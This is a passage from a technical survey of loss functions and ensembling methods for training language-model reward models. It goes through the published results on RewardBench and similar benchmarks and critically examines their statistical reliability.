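The scaled loss scores highest in both comparisons, leading the plain loss by 1.2 and 1.0 points and the margin loss by 1.2 and 0.7. The difference between two single runs on RewardBench has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, so none of these leads is convincing alone. The lead over the plain loss averages 1.1 points. If the two comparisons were independent, the standard error of that average would be about 0.6, leaving the lead just short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The margin loss matches the plain loss in the first comparison and beats it by 0.3 points in the second.

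The absolute scores are probably a little too high, because the team used RewardBench to choose which checkpoint to report. For each run, they evaluated the last checkpoint and the three with the lowest validation loss, and reported the best. If they chose among the three learning rates in the same way, each score is the best of up to 12. Every loss had the same search, so the selection should not favour any one of them.

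The models trained with the plain and margin losses have the same average score but differ considerably by category. The margin model scores 4.1 points higher on Safety and 3.1 points lower on Reasoning, where sampling error is well under a point. The two models do differ, but each loss was run only once, so it is impossible to tell whether the loss or the seed is responsible.

The regression model scored 93.0 without any pairwise loss. Further training with the plain loss lowered its score to 92.7, the margin loss left it at 93.0, and only the scaled loss raised it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of the training matters less than whether it uses all the information in the annotations. Regression uses preference strength indirectly, since the difference between two helpfulness ratings correlates with the preference rating at 0.90. But the regression model had more data, because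 the helpfulness ratings cover responses whose pairs the team had dropped from the preference set.

To get the model that topped the leaderboard with 94.1, the team started from the regression model's weights and moved 1.52 times the distance to the scaled model's weights, in the same direction. They tried nearly 30 such factors, and the 0.4-point gain over the scaled model is well within what chance could produce.

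### Soft targets

The plain, margin and scaled losses all keep falling as the gap grows, so none of them ever treats a gap as wide enough. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, replaced the implied target of certainty with a probability that depends on preference strength. If the quality ratings of the two responses differ by d, the target is p = σ(γd), where γ is a constant that they tuned on validation accuracy. The loss is

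loss = −p log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − (1 − p) log σ(r⁻ − r⁺).

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is σ(gap) − p, where p is the target, and it is zero when the gap equals γd. In the paper's illustration, ratings of 10 and 1 give a target of 0.95, and ratings of 10 and 7 give 0.7, so the loss is lowest at gaps of 2.9 and 0.85. A gap of 3 is about right for the first pair but too wide for the second, where the slope is 0.25 and training pushes the scores back together.

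The method assumes that a slight preference is also an uncertain one. A target of 0.7 means that three annotators in ten would choose the other response, but all ten could agree that one response is slightly better. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) generalizes this kind of label by letting each rating be a number between 0 and 1. Ordinary preference labels are the special case that allows only 0 and 1.

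Kim and colleagues trained reward models from Google's Gemma on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with responses that GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10. Soft targets raised the RewardBench average from 63.6 to 65.7 for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 73.3 to 74.6 for the 7-billion-parameter model. These averages give full weight to the benchmark's fifth category, which consists of older test sets. Over the four main categories, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger gained 0.5. The larger model gained 5.3 points on Chat Hard but lost 6.1 on Reasoning.

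The team also used the reward models for best-of-n sampling and had GPT-4 grade the selected responses on a ten-point scale. With 16 samples, the plain loss scored slightly higher at both sizes. With 256, soft targets scored higher by 0.12 points for the smaller model and 0.04 for the larger. This fits the idea that capping the gap makes the scores harder to exploit, but the test has only 80 conversations.

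### Ties

A tie is a soft target of 0.5. The loss for a tied pair is lowest when both scores are equal, so ties teach the model which differences to ignore. They can only supplement other pairs, because a model that gave all responses the same score would perfectly fit a dataset of only ties. Few datasets contain ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) names the lack of human-labelled ties as its main limitation, and HelpSteer2-Preference dropped its near-ties as unreliable.

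Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, tested ties in reward models for generated video. Annotators passed or failed each video separately on criteria such as whether bodies looked deformed. The team paired passes with fails to make 350,000 ordinary preference pairs, and passes with other passes to make 150,000 ties. Because the videos in a pair could come from different prompts, these data also determine the prompt-dependent constant that ordinary preference data leave undetermined.

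| Training pairs | Accuracy (%) | Human fidelity of the trained video model | Motion quality of the trained video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 77.63 | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Ties between passes and between fails | 77.78 | 0.870 | 0.069 |
| Ties between passes only | 78.27 | 0.900 | 0.330 |

Adding ties between passing videos raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, a small gain particularly since another table in the paper lists 78.48 for what appears to be the same model. The video model trained with the resulting scores improved more clearly. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the ties limiting the spread of scores among good videos. Without ties, the reward model can give a few passing videos extremely high scores because of some superficial feature, which the video model then learns to produce.

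Adding 150,000 ties between failed videos removed most of the benefit. Two failed videos are rarely equally bad, so calling them tied is often wrong. Lian and colleagues suggest using ties only when a shared label means that two items are of practically the same quality, not just that both are on the same side of a threshold.

### Ratings as intervals of the score gap

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes a model of ties that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. In this model, a response wins with probability σ(gap − α), and the probability left after both possible wins is the probability of a tie. The negative logarithm of σ(gap − α) is the margin loss with a constant margin α, so the margin can be interpreted as the lead a response needs before an annotator will declare a winner.

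Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, extend this idea to several levels of preference. They assume that an annotator perceives the score gap with some random error and reports the interval in which the perceived gap falls. Thresholds ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃ separate a tie from slightly better, slightly better from better, and better from much better. Their mirror images −ζ₁, −ζ₂ and −ζ₃ do the same when the other response is preferable. With logistic errors, the probability of rating k in favour of the first response is

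P(k) = σ(ζₖ₊₁ − gap) − σ(ζₖ − gap),

where ζ₄ is infinite. A tie has probability σ(ζ₁ − gap) − σ(−ζ₁ − gap). The loss is −log P for the rating that the annotator gave, and training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model.

Suppose the thresholds are 1, 2 and 3 and the gap is 3. The model then gives "much better" a probability of 0.50, "better" 0.23, "slightly better" 0.15, a tie 0.10 and a preference for the other response 0.02. If the rating is "much better", the loss is 0.693, the same as the margin loss in the earlier example. The top level's loss always takes the margin form, −log σ(gap − ζ₃), because that level has no upper limit. The lower levels do have an upper limit. For "better", the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.5, halfway between its two thresholds, and at a gap of 3 its gradient, of size 0.23, pushes the scores together, whereas the margin loss would still push them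 apart.

Afsharrad and colleagues object to hand-set margins and weights for two reasons. The numbers don't come from a model of how people assign ratings, so nothing determines whether a strong preference should count twice or three times as much as a weak one. Developers must also choose them again whenever the rating scale changes. Learned thresholds avoid both problems in principle, but they need a constraint. If every score gap already lies in the right interval, doubling all scores and thresholds lowers the loss further, so training never converges. The team therefore added a penalty on the squared thresholds. The best penalty weight ranged from 0.1 to 5 depending on the model and dataset, so developers must still search for one constant in place of the margins.

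They also tried a version in which the thresholds for the two directions can differ, and an "all-threshold" loss, which sums a penalty for every threshold on the wrong side of the gap.

### What learned thresholds add

Afsharrad and colleagues compared their three methods with the margin loss, the scaled loss and soft targets, using three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets with strength ratings, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. The table gives the RewardBench average for each of the six combinations of model and dataset, and then the means over all six for RewardBench and RM-Bench.

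| Method | HelpSteer2, Llama | HelpSteer2, Mistral | HelpSteer2, Zephyr | HelpSteer3, Llama | HelpSteer3, Mistral | HelpSteer3, Zephyr | RewardBench mean | RM-Bench mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | 80.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 77.1 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled loss | 75.7 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft targets | 72.2 | 69.4 | 80.7 | 80.5 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 73.8 | 59.9 |
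| Symmetric thresholds | 84.3 | 77.9 | 76.8 | 80.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Asymmetric thresholds | 80.9 | 76.7 | 77.7 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 68.5 | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| All-threshold loss | 82.0 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 75.3 | 60.7 |

Symmetric thresholds have the best mean on both benchmarks and score highest in three of the six RewardBench settings. They beat the margin loss by 3.1 points on average and never score below it. They beat the scaled loss by 1.8 points on average, but the difference ranges from 8.6 points ahead to 2.1 behind, so the average has a standard error of about 1.6. The scaled loss beats the margin loss in five of the six settings, consistent with HelpSteer2-Preference, but the margin loss is slightly ahead on RM-Bench.

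The asymmetric version scores 3.4 points lower than the symmetric one on average and 7.9 points lower in one setting, which is a reason for caution. It adds only three parameters to a model with billions, and it could learn the symmetric solution if that were best. Either the thresholds are hard to train or the results vary a great deal between runs. All the runs used the same seed.

These comparisons leave out the plain loss, which appears only in an error analysis. There, the plain model trained from Llama on HelpSteer2 ordered 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, and the model with symmetric thresholds got 282 wrong. These counts don't fit the main results, because the category scores behind the 84.3 in the table imply at least 390 errors, regardless of how the Reasoning errors divide between mathematics and code. The paper therefore doesn't establish how much the thresholds improve on a loss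 that ignores preference strength.

In the same analysis, when the plain model ordered a pair wrongly, it scored the rejected response 3.8 higher than the chosen one on average. When the threshold model was wrong, the average gap was 0.5. Afsharrad and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign of better calibration, but part of the difference must come from the penalty on the thresholds, which keeps all scores small, including those of correctly ordered pairs.

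The thresholds do let the model predict the rating itself. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it predicted the exact level 30 percent of the time and came within one level 73 percent of the time. When the team fitted thresholds afterwards to models trained with the other losses, the best of them predicted the exact level 16 percent of the time and came within one level 49 percent of the time. They fitted these thresholds to gaps on the training pairs, which tend to be wider than gaps on new pairs, so fitting them on held-out data might have narrowed the difference.

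In one robustness test, they moved every rating up or down one level at random, which turned half of the slight preferences into ties but never reversed a preference. The RewardBench average stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 across several levels of this noise, compared with 84.3 for clean labels. A simple explanation is that accuracy depends mainly on the direction of the preference and at most on a rough idea of its strength. They instead credit the thresholds with absorbing systematic bias, but thresholds cannot absorb an error whose direction is random.

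### A distribution of ratings for each response

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also uses an ordered scale, but applies it to single responses. Its Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model has no added linear layer. It reads off the probabilities that the language model assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as the next token and treats them as a distribution over quality ratings. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response:

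P(chosen preferred) = Σₛ p⁺(s) × P(rejected rating < s).

Suppose the chosen response gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, while the rejected response is equally likely to get a 6 or a 4. A 7 is always higher than the rejected response's rating, and a 5 is higher half the time, so the chosen response is rated higher with probability 0.8, and the loss is 0.22. Each response's final score is its mean rating. This method doesn't need strength labels, and a wide distribution can show that the model is unsure.

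The loss still depends only on comparisons, so moving both distributions up by one rating doesn't change it unless they reach the end of the scale. An optional second method anchors the scale by using a label of good, normal or bad for each response to move probability towards ratings 7 to 9, 4 to 6 or 1 to 3, respectively.

In an ablation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, replacing the new loss with the plain one lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points on every benchmark tested. A separate experiment on role-playing data included the margin loss and measured pair accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B.

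| Method | Role-play data only (%) | Role-play and general data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 70.4 | 73.8 |
| Margin loss | 71.0 | 75.3 |
| Rating distribution | 71.3 | 74.4 |
| Rating distribution with quality labels | 72.1 | 75.8 |

Without quality labels, the rating distribution gains 0.6 to 0.9 points over the plain loss, and the margin loss beats it on the mixed data. The labels add another 0.8 and 1.4 points, but on RewardBench they lower the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 91.3 to 88.9. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* attributes such drops to noise in the quality labels for general data, which came mostly from an AI annotator. The role-play labels, where the gains were consistent, came from more careful human annotation.

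## Focal, hinge and other reshaped losses

Researchers have also tried to improve the loss without information about preference strength, by changing how each pair's weight depends on its score gap. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared seven such losses with the standard one.

### What each loss does to a pair

In the table, p = σ(r⁺ − r⁻) is the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's choice. The last three columns give the push on each score for an easy pair (a gap of 3), a borderline pair (0.5) and a misranked pair (−3). A negative push moves the two scores closer together. The table uses the illustrative constants γ = 2, m = 1, t = −1 and T = 2.

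| Loss | Formula | Easy | Borderline | Misranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | −log p | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Focal | −(1 − p)^γ log p | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 1.13 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − gap) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Margin mean squared error | (gap − m)² | −4 | 1 | 8 |
| Tempered log | (1 − p^(1−t)) / (1 − t) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Temperature | −log σ(gap / T) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Cross-entropy (scores centred on zero) | −log σ(r⁺) − log(1 − σ(r⁻)) | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

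Focal loss comes from image recognition, where it stops large numbers of easy examples from dominating training. In reward modeling, it gives a misranked pair a gradient about eight times as large as a borderline pair's, compared with 2.5 times under the standard loss. The seventh alternative, a variant used for the InternLM2 reward models, reduces the weight only of correctly ordered pairs. With γ = 2, the size of its gradient jumps from 0.5 to 1.19 as the gap rises above zero, so pairs that are barely in the right order get the largest gradient.

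Hinge loss, which is also used in support vector machines, pushes the two responses' scores apart with a constant gradient until the gap reaches the margin m, then stops. Margin mean squared error treats m as an exact target, so it pulls the scores back together when the gap exceeds m, even if one response is far better.

The tempered log does nearly the opposite of focal loss. Its gradient is largest for pairs the model ranks correctly by a small margin and almost vanishes for badly misranked ones. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but the model also learns little from its worst mistakes. *FocalPO* (2025) similarly gives misranked pairs less weight by multiplying the loss by a factor close to p^γ. It does this in direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

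A temperature only changes the scale of the scores. Doubling all of a model's scores and raising T from 1 to 2 leaves the loss unchanged, and the final linear layer can produce either set of scores. The temperature can affect training, but not which ordering best fits the data.

### The Skywork-Reward comparison

Liu and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2-27B-it on about 80,000 preference pairs with each loss. These are the RewardBench scores.

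| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal, InternLM2 variant | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin mean squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
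| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The paper concludes that the Bradley-Terry loss is the best overall, but the top five losses score within half a point of each other, a difference that could easily be chance with single runs. Liu and colleagues also retrained the 27B model with the standard loss after removing a few thousand pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench. The average score rose by 0.5 points, as much as the spread among the top five losses, and the Reasoning score by 2.0.

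The standard loss ranks first because of the Chat category, where it leads the temperature and focal losses by 1.5 points, or about five of the 358 pairs. Across the other three categories, the temperature loss averages 93.6, focal loss 93.4 and the standard loss 93.2. The ranking could easily change in a second run.

The tempered log and margin mean squared error are 0.9 and 1.5 points behind, which could still be chance. But margin mean squared error loses 5.6 points on Chat, about 20 pairs, which is less likely to be chance. The paper reports one run per loss and one learning rate for the 27B model, and it doesn't give the constants used in the losses, except to say that t is negative. Other settings might have changed the order.

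Unsurprisingly, focal loss adds little. The standard loss already weights each pair by 1 − p, which grows as the model's prediction gets worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this "a form of implicit hard-example mining". Focal loss makes this weighting steeper, including for mislabelled pairs.

*AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) also uses a focal Bradley-Terry loss, combined with a temperature and with weights based on the square root of preference strength. It doesn't test the effect of the focal term, because the baselines use the same loss and no ablation removes that term. The comparison with the baselines therefore measures only the changes to the architecture. AdaJudge adds small transformer blocks after the base model and summarises the response in three ways: by its last token, by the average over its tokens and by a learned weighted average. Another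 network sets the weight of each summary. These changes raised RM-Bench scores by 1.8, 3.2 and 3.8 points for three base models, compared with the usual last-token summary.

### Why separate scoring did so badly

Cross-entropy is the only loss in the Skywork comparison that clearly fails. Its average score is 6.2 points below that of the standard loss, and 5.2 of those points come from Chat, where it scores 20.9 points lower. However, it has the highest Safety score of all the losses compared.

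Cross-entropy loss treats each response as a separate example to classify as chosen or rejected. It is low only when chosen responses score well above zero and rejected ones well below. If the chosen response scores 6 and the rejected one 4, the order is right, and the standard loss pushes the scores apart with a gradient of only 0.12. Cross-entropy barely changes the chosen score but pushes the rejected one down with a gradient of 0.98.

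Preference labels rarely support such an absolute standard. A mediocre answer to a hard question can be chosen, while a very good answer to an easy question can be rejected because the other answer was slightly better. To classify both correctly, the model must learn how good the competing answers to each prompt tend to be. The standard loss avoids this problem because anything that shifts both responses' scores equally cancels out.

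The makeup of the Skywork data fits this explanation. Nearly three quarters of the pairs come from a synthetic collection called Magpie, in which another reward model scored five responses to each prompt and the highest- and lowest-scoring became a pair. The lowest-scoring of the five may still be a good answer. In the safety data, by contrast, the chosen response refuses a harmful request or complies with a harmless one, so the prompt and response alone determine the label. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation and left the reasons for the alternatives' failure to future work.

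Scoring each response separately can also give better results. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order and need not predict the probability of each preference. If a classifier correctly labels both responses in a pair, it has also ordered them correctly. Reducing classification errors therefore reduces an upper bound on ordering errors. The bound can be loose, as the pair with scores of 6 and 4 shows.

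The experiments trained small models on fixed embeddings of responses from six language models, using prompts from HH-RLHF. A gold reward model supplied the preferences, with a controlled amount of random error. Each trained model then picked the best of 500 responses, and the gold model scored its choice. With 40,000 labelled pairs, classification held up better as the error rate rose towards 38 percent, while the Bradley-Terry loss did better when fewer than 10 percent of labels were wrong.

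The two results are compatible. Sun and colleagues drew both responses in a pair at random from the same language model, so a response's chance of winning reflected its rank among typical answers to that prompt, which is the ranking best-of-n sampling needs. Skywork's pairs of highest- and lowest-ranked responses, by contrast, probably have fewer wrong labels, and RewardBench compares responses from many sources.

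Absolute labels remove this difficulty. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that regression on ratings beat Bradley-Terry training by a large margin across its pool of base models, though by much less for stronger ones such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The regression models score responses separately, like the one in HelpSteer2-Preference, but they learn from ratings with a fixed meaning.

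### The distance between two responses inside the model

All the losses so far change the gradient with respect to the scores. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) show in *When Distance Distracts* that the resulting parameter update also depends on how differently the model represents the two responses.

The score is a linear function of the model's internal state h at the end of the response, r = w · h + b. For one pair, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the weights w therefore has size

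(1 − p) × ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖.

The first factor measures the prediction error and the second measures the distance between the two internal states. If two pairs both have a score gap of zero but their distances are 5 and 20, the second pair has four times the influence on w. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gradient that also grows with distance, assuming that the network changes smoothly. In their measurements, pairs with similar score gaps had larger gradients when their internal states were further apart.

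Subtle comparisons produce weaker gradients. The model represents a refusal and a harmful answer very differently, but it represents a correct program and a copy with one wrong variable almost identically. On RewardBench, Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances between representations and the weakest gradients.

The proposed correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

μ / (‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ + ε),

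where μ is a running average of the distance and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training treats this weight as fixed, so the model cannot reduce its loss by moving representations apart. With μ = 10, the two pairs above get weights of 2 and 0.5, which makes their gradients on w equal in size. The correction is only partial, however. A step on w changes a pair's gap in proportion to the gradient times the distance, so the more distant pair's gap still moves four times as far. Under the standard loss it moves 16 times as far.

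Xie and colleagues trained two small base models on 80,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. They also used the dataset's ratings to test margin and scaled losses. Another baseline was label smoothing, which gives every pair the same soft target.

| Loss | gemma-2b-it, average | gemma-2b-it, Reasoning | Llama-3.2-3B, average | Llama-3.2-3B, Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.2 | 75.4 | 75.2 | 71.7 |
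| Margin | 71.2 | 73.0 | 74.2 | 70.0 |
| Scaled | 72.5 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 72.8 |
| Label smoothing | 70.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 72.5 |
| NormBT | 73.6 | 80.7 | 77.0 | 76.9 |

For the two models, NormBT's average is 1.3 and 1.7 points above the plain loss, 2.3 and 2.8 above the margin loss, and 1.0 and 2.1 above the scaled loss. The plain loss's category scores for Llama average 74.7, not the printed 75.2, so the gain there may be larger. On the Skywork data, NormBT beat the plain loss by 1.5 and 1.2 points. In all four comparisons with the plain loss, most of the improvement came from Reasoning, as the theory predicts. For Llama trained on the Skywork data, Chat fell by 2.2 points and Safety by 1.1.

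The paper includes a comparison repeated with five seeds per loss, which is rare in this literature. Using 40,000 pairs and gemma-2b-it, NormBT gained 1.46 points on average, with a reported uncertainty of 0.61, and 5.16 points on Reasoning, with an uncertainty of 2.13. If these uncertainties are standard errors, both gains are about 2.4 standard errors from zero, and the difference between two single runs, one with each loss, has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for the average and 4.8 for Reasoning. Any one of the four main comparisons could therefore be due to chance, but they agree with the repeated runs, which makes a real effect likely in this setting.

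It is less clear whether this extends to stronger models. Xie and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, in which the step is proportional to the gradient. Liu and colleagues used AdamW, which adjusts for the recent size of gradients but does not equalise the pairs within a batch. The plain baselines may also have been undertrained. Llama-3.2-3B scored 67.1 on Reasoning after training on Skywork's cleaned data, while Liu and colleagues got 96.7 from an 8-billion-parameter Llama with the same data. The larger model should do better, but the gap is nearly 30 points, so better training of the baselines might have brought similar gains.

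The method is sensitive to its details. With gemma-2b-it, removing the running average lowered the score to 67.8, well below the score with the plain loss. Measuring distance by cosine similarity gave 71.9. Making the running average respond faster, with a coefficient of 0.7 instead of 0.9, left a gain of only 0.3 points.

Adding preference strength to NormBT did not help. NormBT scored 73.6 alone, 72.3 with the margin loss and 73.4 with the scaled loss. On other benchmarks, NormBT beat its plain counterpart by 1.1 points on RM-Bench and by 4.1 on RewardBench 2, where both models scored low (34.2 and 30.1). In best-of-n sampling with up to 402 responses, a gold reward model also gave higher scores to the responses that NormBT selected.

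Nearby representations can also mean that two responses are nearly equivalent. The label then carries little information, but NormBT still gives the pair more weight. Xie and colleagues left out pairs with identical ratings and warn that noisy data or near-duplicates may need special care. NormBT would give more weight to pairs like the nearly identical questions about a running routine in HH-RLHF.

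### Centring, length normalisation and a larger reward head

Other changes affect the scores themselves. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on a reward model that judges responses to images as well as text. The tests used Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the base model and about 200,000 preference pairs.

The first was centring, which used the same kind of penalty as Eisenstein and colleagues, on the squared sum of each pair's scores. Performance generally declined as the penalty's weight rose from 0 to 0.1. In an ensemble, where members' scores must be comparable, the penalty can still be worth a small drop in performance.

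*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposed a looser form of centring that pulls the sum of all scores in a batch towards zero, with the aim of restraining extreme scores and reducing over-optimisation. When Xie and colleagues added this penalty to the plain loss, the RewardBench average stayed at 72.2.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to counter reward models' tendency to favour long responses by dividing each score by the logarithm of the response's length. This brought no improvement. The formula penalises length only when scores are positive. A score of −2 becomes −0.43 for a response of length 100 and −0.29 for one of length 1,000, so the longer response ranks higher.

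Their largest gain came from replacing the usual linear layer, or reward head, with a small network. The table gives results on two benchmarks of responses to images and text. SiLU and tanh are nonlinear functions applied between layers.

| Layers in the reward head | Function between layers | VL-RewardBench (%) | MM-RLHF-RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| 2 | None | 71.7 | 90.0 |
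| 2 | Tanh | 74.8 | 90.1 |
| 2 | SiLU | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| 3 | SiLU | 71.4 | 90.6 |
| 4 | SiLU | 69.1 | 88.2 |
| 5 | SiLU | 73.5 | 88.8 |

Two layers with SiLU raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.2 to 76.5 percent, and the team adopted this design. But adding a third layer removed almost all of the gain, a fourth lowered accuracy below the starting point, and a fifth raised it again by 4.4 points. There is no obvious reason why three or four layers should be worse than both two and five. Most of the change comes from the benchmark's hallucination category, where accuracy was 67.4, 79.7, 67.2, 63.4 and 73.2 percent with one, two, three, four and five layers.

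The second row also suggests that the results are noisy. Two linear layers with nothing between them can't represent anything that one linear layer can't, though they may train differently. Yet accuracy on MM-RLHF-RewardBench rose by 2.9 points with two layers, half the gain credited to the best design. With only one result per row, the table can't be used to separate the benefit of a nonlinear head from chance variation between runs.

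## How ensembles are built and what they add to accuracy

An ensemble combines several reward models, called its members, to take advantage of the variation between training runs. If the members make different mistakes, those that rank a pair of responses correctly can outweigh one that ranks it incorrectly. Most ensembles average the members' scores for each response. In others, each member votes for the response it scores higher.

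### Where the differences between members come from

The easiest way to build an ensemble is to fine-tune one base model several times with different seeds. Developers can make the members more varied by changing the learning rate or by training each one on a different sample of the data. But the members all start from the same pretrained network, so they represent responses in similar ways and tend to make the same mistakes.

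Ensemble members differ more when they come from separately pretrained models. A laboratory that pretrains its own models can repeat the pretraining with a new seed. Eisenstein and colleagues found this more effective than changing only the fine-tuning seed. Repeating pretraining is expensive, so most developers have to combine public base models instead, which differ in architecture and pretraining data as well as seed.

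### How far averaging and voting can go

Suppose that each member's score gap on a pair is the true gap plus an error. The errors have variance s², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. Averaging k gaps adds up k variances and k(k − 1) covariances and divides the total by k²:

variance of the average = (k × s² + k(k − 1) × ρs²) / k² = s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If each member's error has variance s² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the average of K members has an error variance of ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/K. With five members, this is 0.84 s² if ρ is 0.8 and 0.36 s² if ρ is 0.2. Adding members shrinks only the second term, so two members with a correlation of 0.2 have a lower variance (0.6 s²) than any number of members with a correlation of 0.8, whose variance can't fall below 0.8 s².

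Independent members would make ensembles look very attractive. If five members each order 70 percent of pairs correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

The vote would therefore be about 84 percent accurate. The table shows how correlation between errors affects this gain when the scores of five such members are averaged. It assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution and that the true gap is the same for every pair.

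| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average | Accuracy of one member (%) | Accuracy of the average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 s² | 70 | 88.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 s² | 70 | 80.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 s² | 70 | 71.6 |

(Averaging beats voting in the independent case because it also uses the sizes of the gaps.)

Members that differ only in their fine-tuning seed belong near the bottom row. For models with accuracies in the high sixties, this calculation matches the disagreement between repeated runs in *Poolwise* when ρ is between about 0.8 and 0.87, so five seeds should gain 1 to 1.6 points. Measured gains are about as small. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models to score summaries, changing only the order of the data. Their plot shows accuracies between roughly 75.8 and 76.5 percent on 92,000 new pairs, both for the two models and for weighted averages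 of their scores.

The variance formula also gives the number of independent members that would carry as much information as k correlated ones: k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Researchers have applied it to panels of language models prompted to act as judges, where each verdict counts as right or wrong and ρ is the correlation between mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling e-commerce data, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Their mistakes correlated at 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 between families. The average was 0.36, which makes the 21 judges worth about 2.6 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise this to at most 2.8. The panel still did better than any single judge in it.

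In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven families were equivalent to 2.0–2.5 independent votes, and the panel did slightly worse or barely better than its best member. By the same measure, the *Poolwise* runs have a correlation of about 0.6, so five of them would be equivalent to 1.5 independent votes. Changing the model family seems to reduce shared mistakes considerably more than changing the seed does, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

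### Putting the scores on one scale

Combining scores makes sense only if they are comparable. The Bradley-Terry loss lets all of a model's scores for a prompt shift by a constant, and this constant can differ a good deal between ensemble members. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) compared how ten independently trained reward models scored the same chosen response. On every dataset, the median variance across the ten models exceeded 3.81, a standard deviation of nearly 2. Some of this spread may come from the arbitrary constants rather than disagreement about quality.

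Before taking the minimum or median of the members' scores, developers can remove each member's constant offset by subtracting its mean score over several responses to the same prompt. If there is only one response to score, they need a centring penalty during training instead.

Differences in scale can distort even a plain average. Suppose two members score response A higher than response B by 1.2 and 0.8, while a third, whose gaps are typically five times as wide, scores B higher by 3. The average gap is −0.33, so the ensemble prefers B. Dividing the third member's scores by five changes the average to 0.47 in favour of A. The Bradley-Terry loss should in principle fix the scale, since σ(gap) should match the share of annotators who prefer the chosen response, but in practice the scale also depends on how long training lasts, and adding a margin to the loss increases it. A vote among the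 members avoids the problem but ignores how wide each gap is.

The safest way to rescale is to divide each member's scores by their standard deviation over a large set of prompts. Using a separate standard deviation for each prompt can magnify trivial differences. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this problem for a policy trained on several rewards, one of them for length. In some groups of four responses, all the length rewards lay between 0.61 and 0.76, but standardising them within the group gave them the same variance as any other reward. The same would happen to the scores of an ensemble member that rated four responses almost equally.

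### Combining different base models

Zhang and colleagues tested mixed ensembles in their work on BaseReward, a reward model for images and text. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on the same seven preference datasets and combined their scores in three ways: a plain average and two averages weighted by either each model's accuracy or its mean score gap on 1,000 held-out pairs. The multimodal column averages three benchmarks with images, and the text column averages RewardBench and RM-Bench.

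| Model or ensemble | Multimodal average (%) | Text average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.0 | 74.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Both, weighted by accuracy | 81.2 | 77.6 |
| Both, weighted by mean gap | 80.4 | 77.7 |
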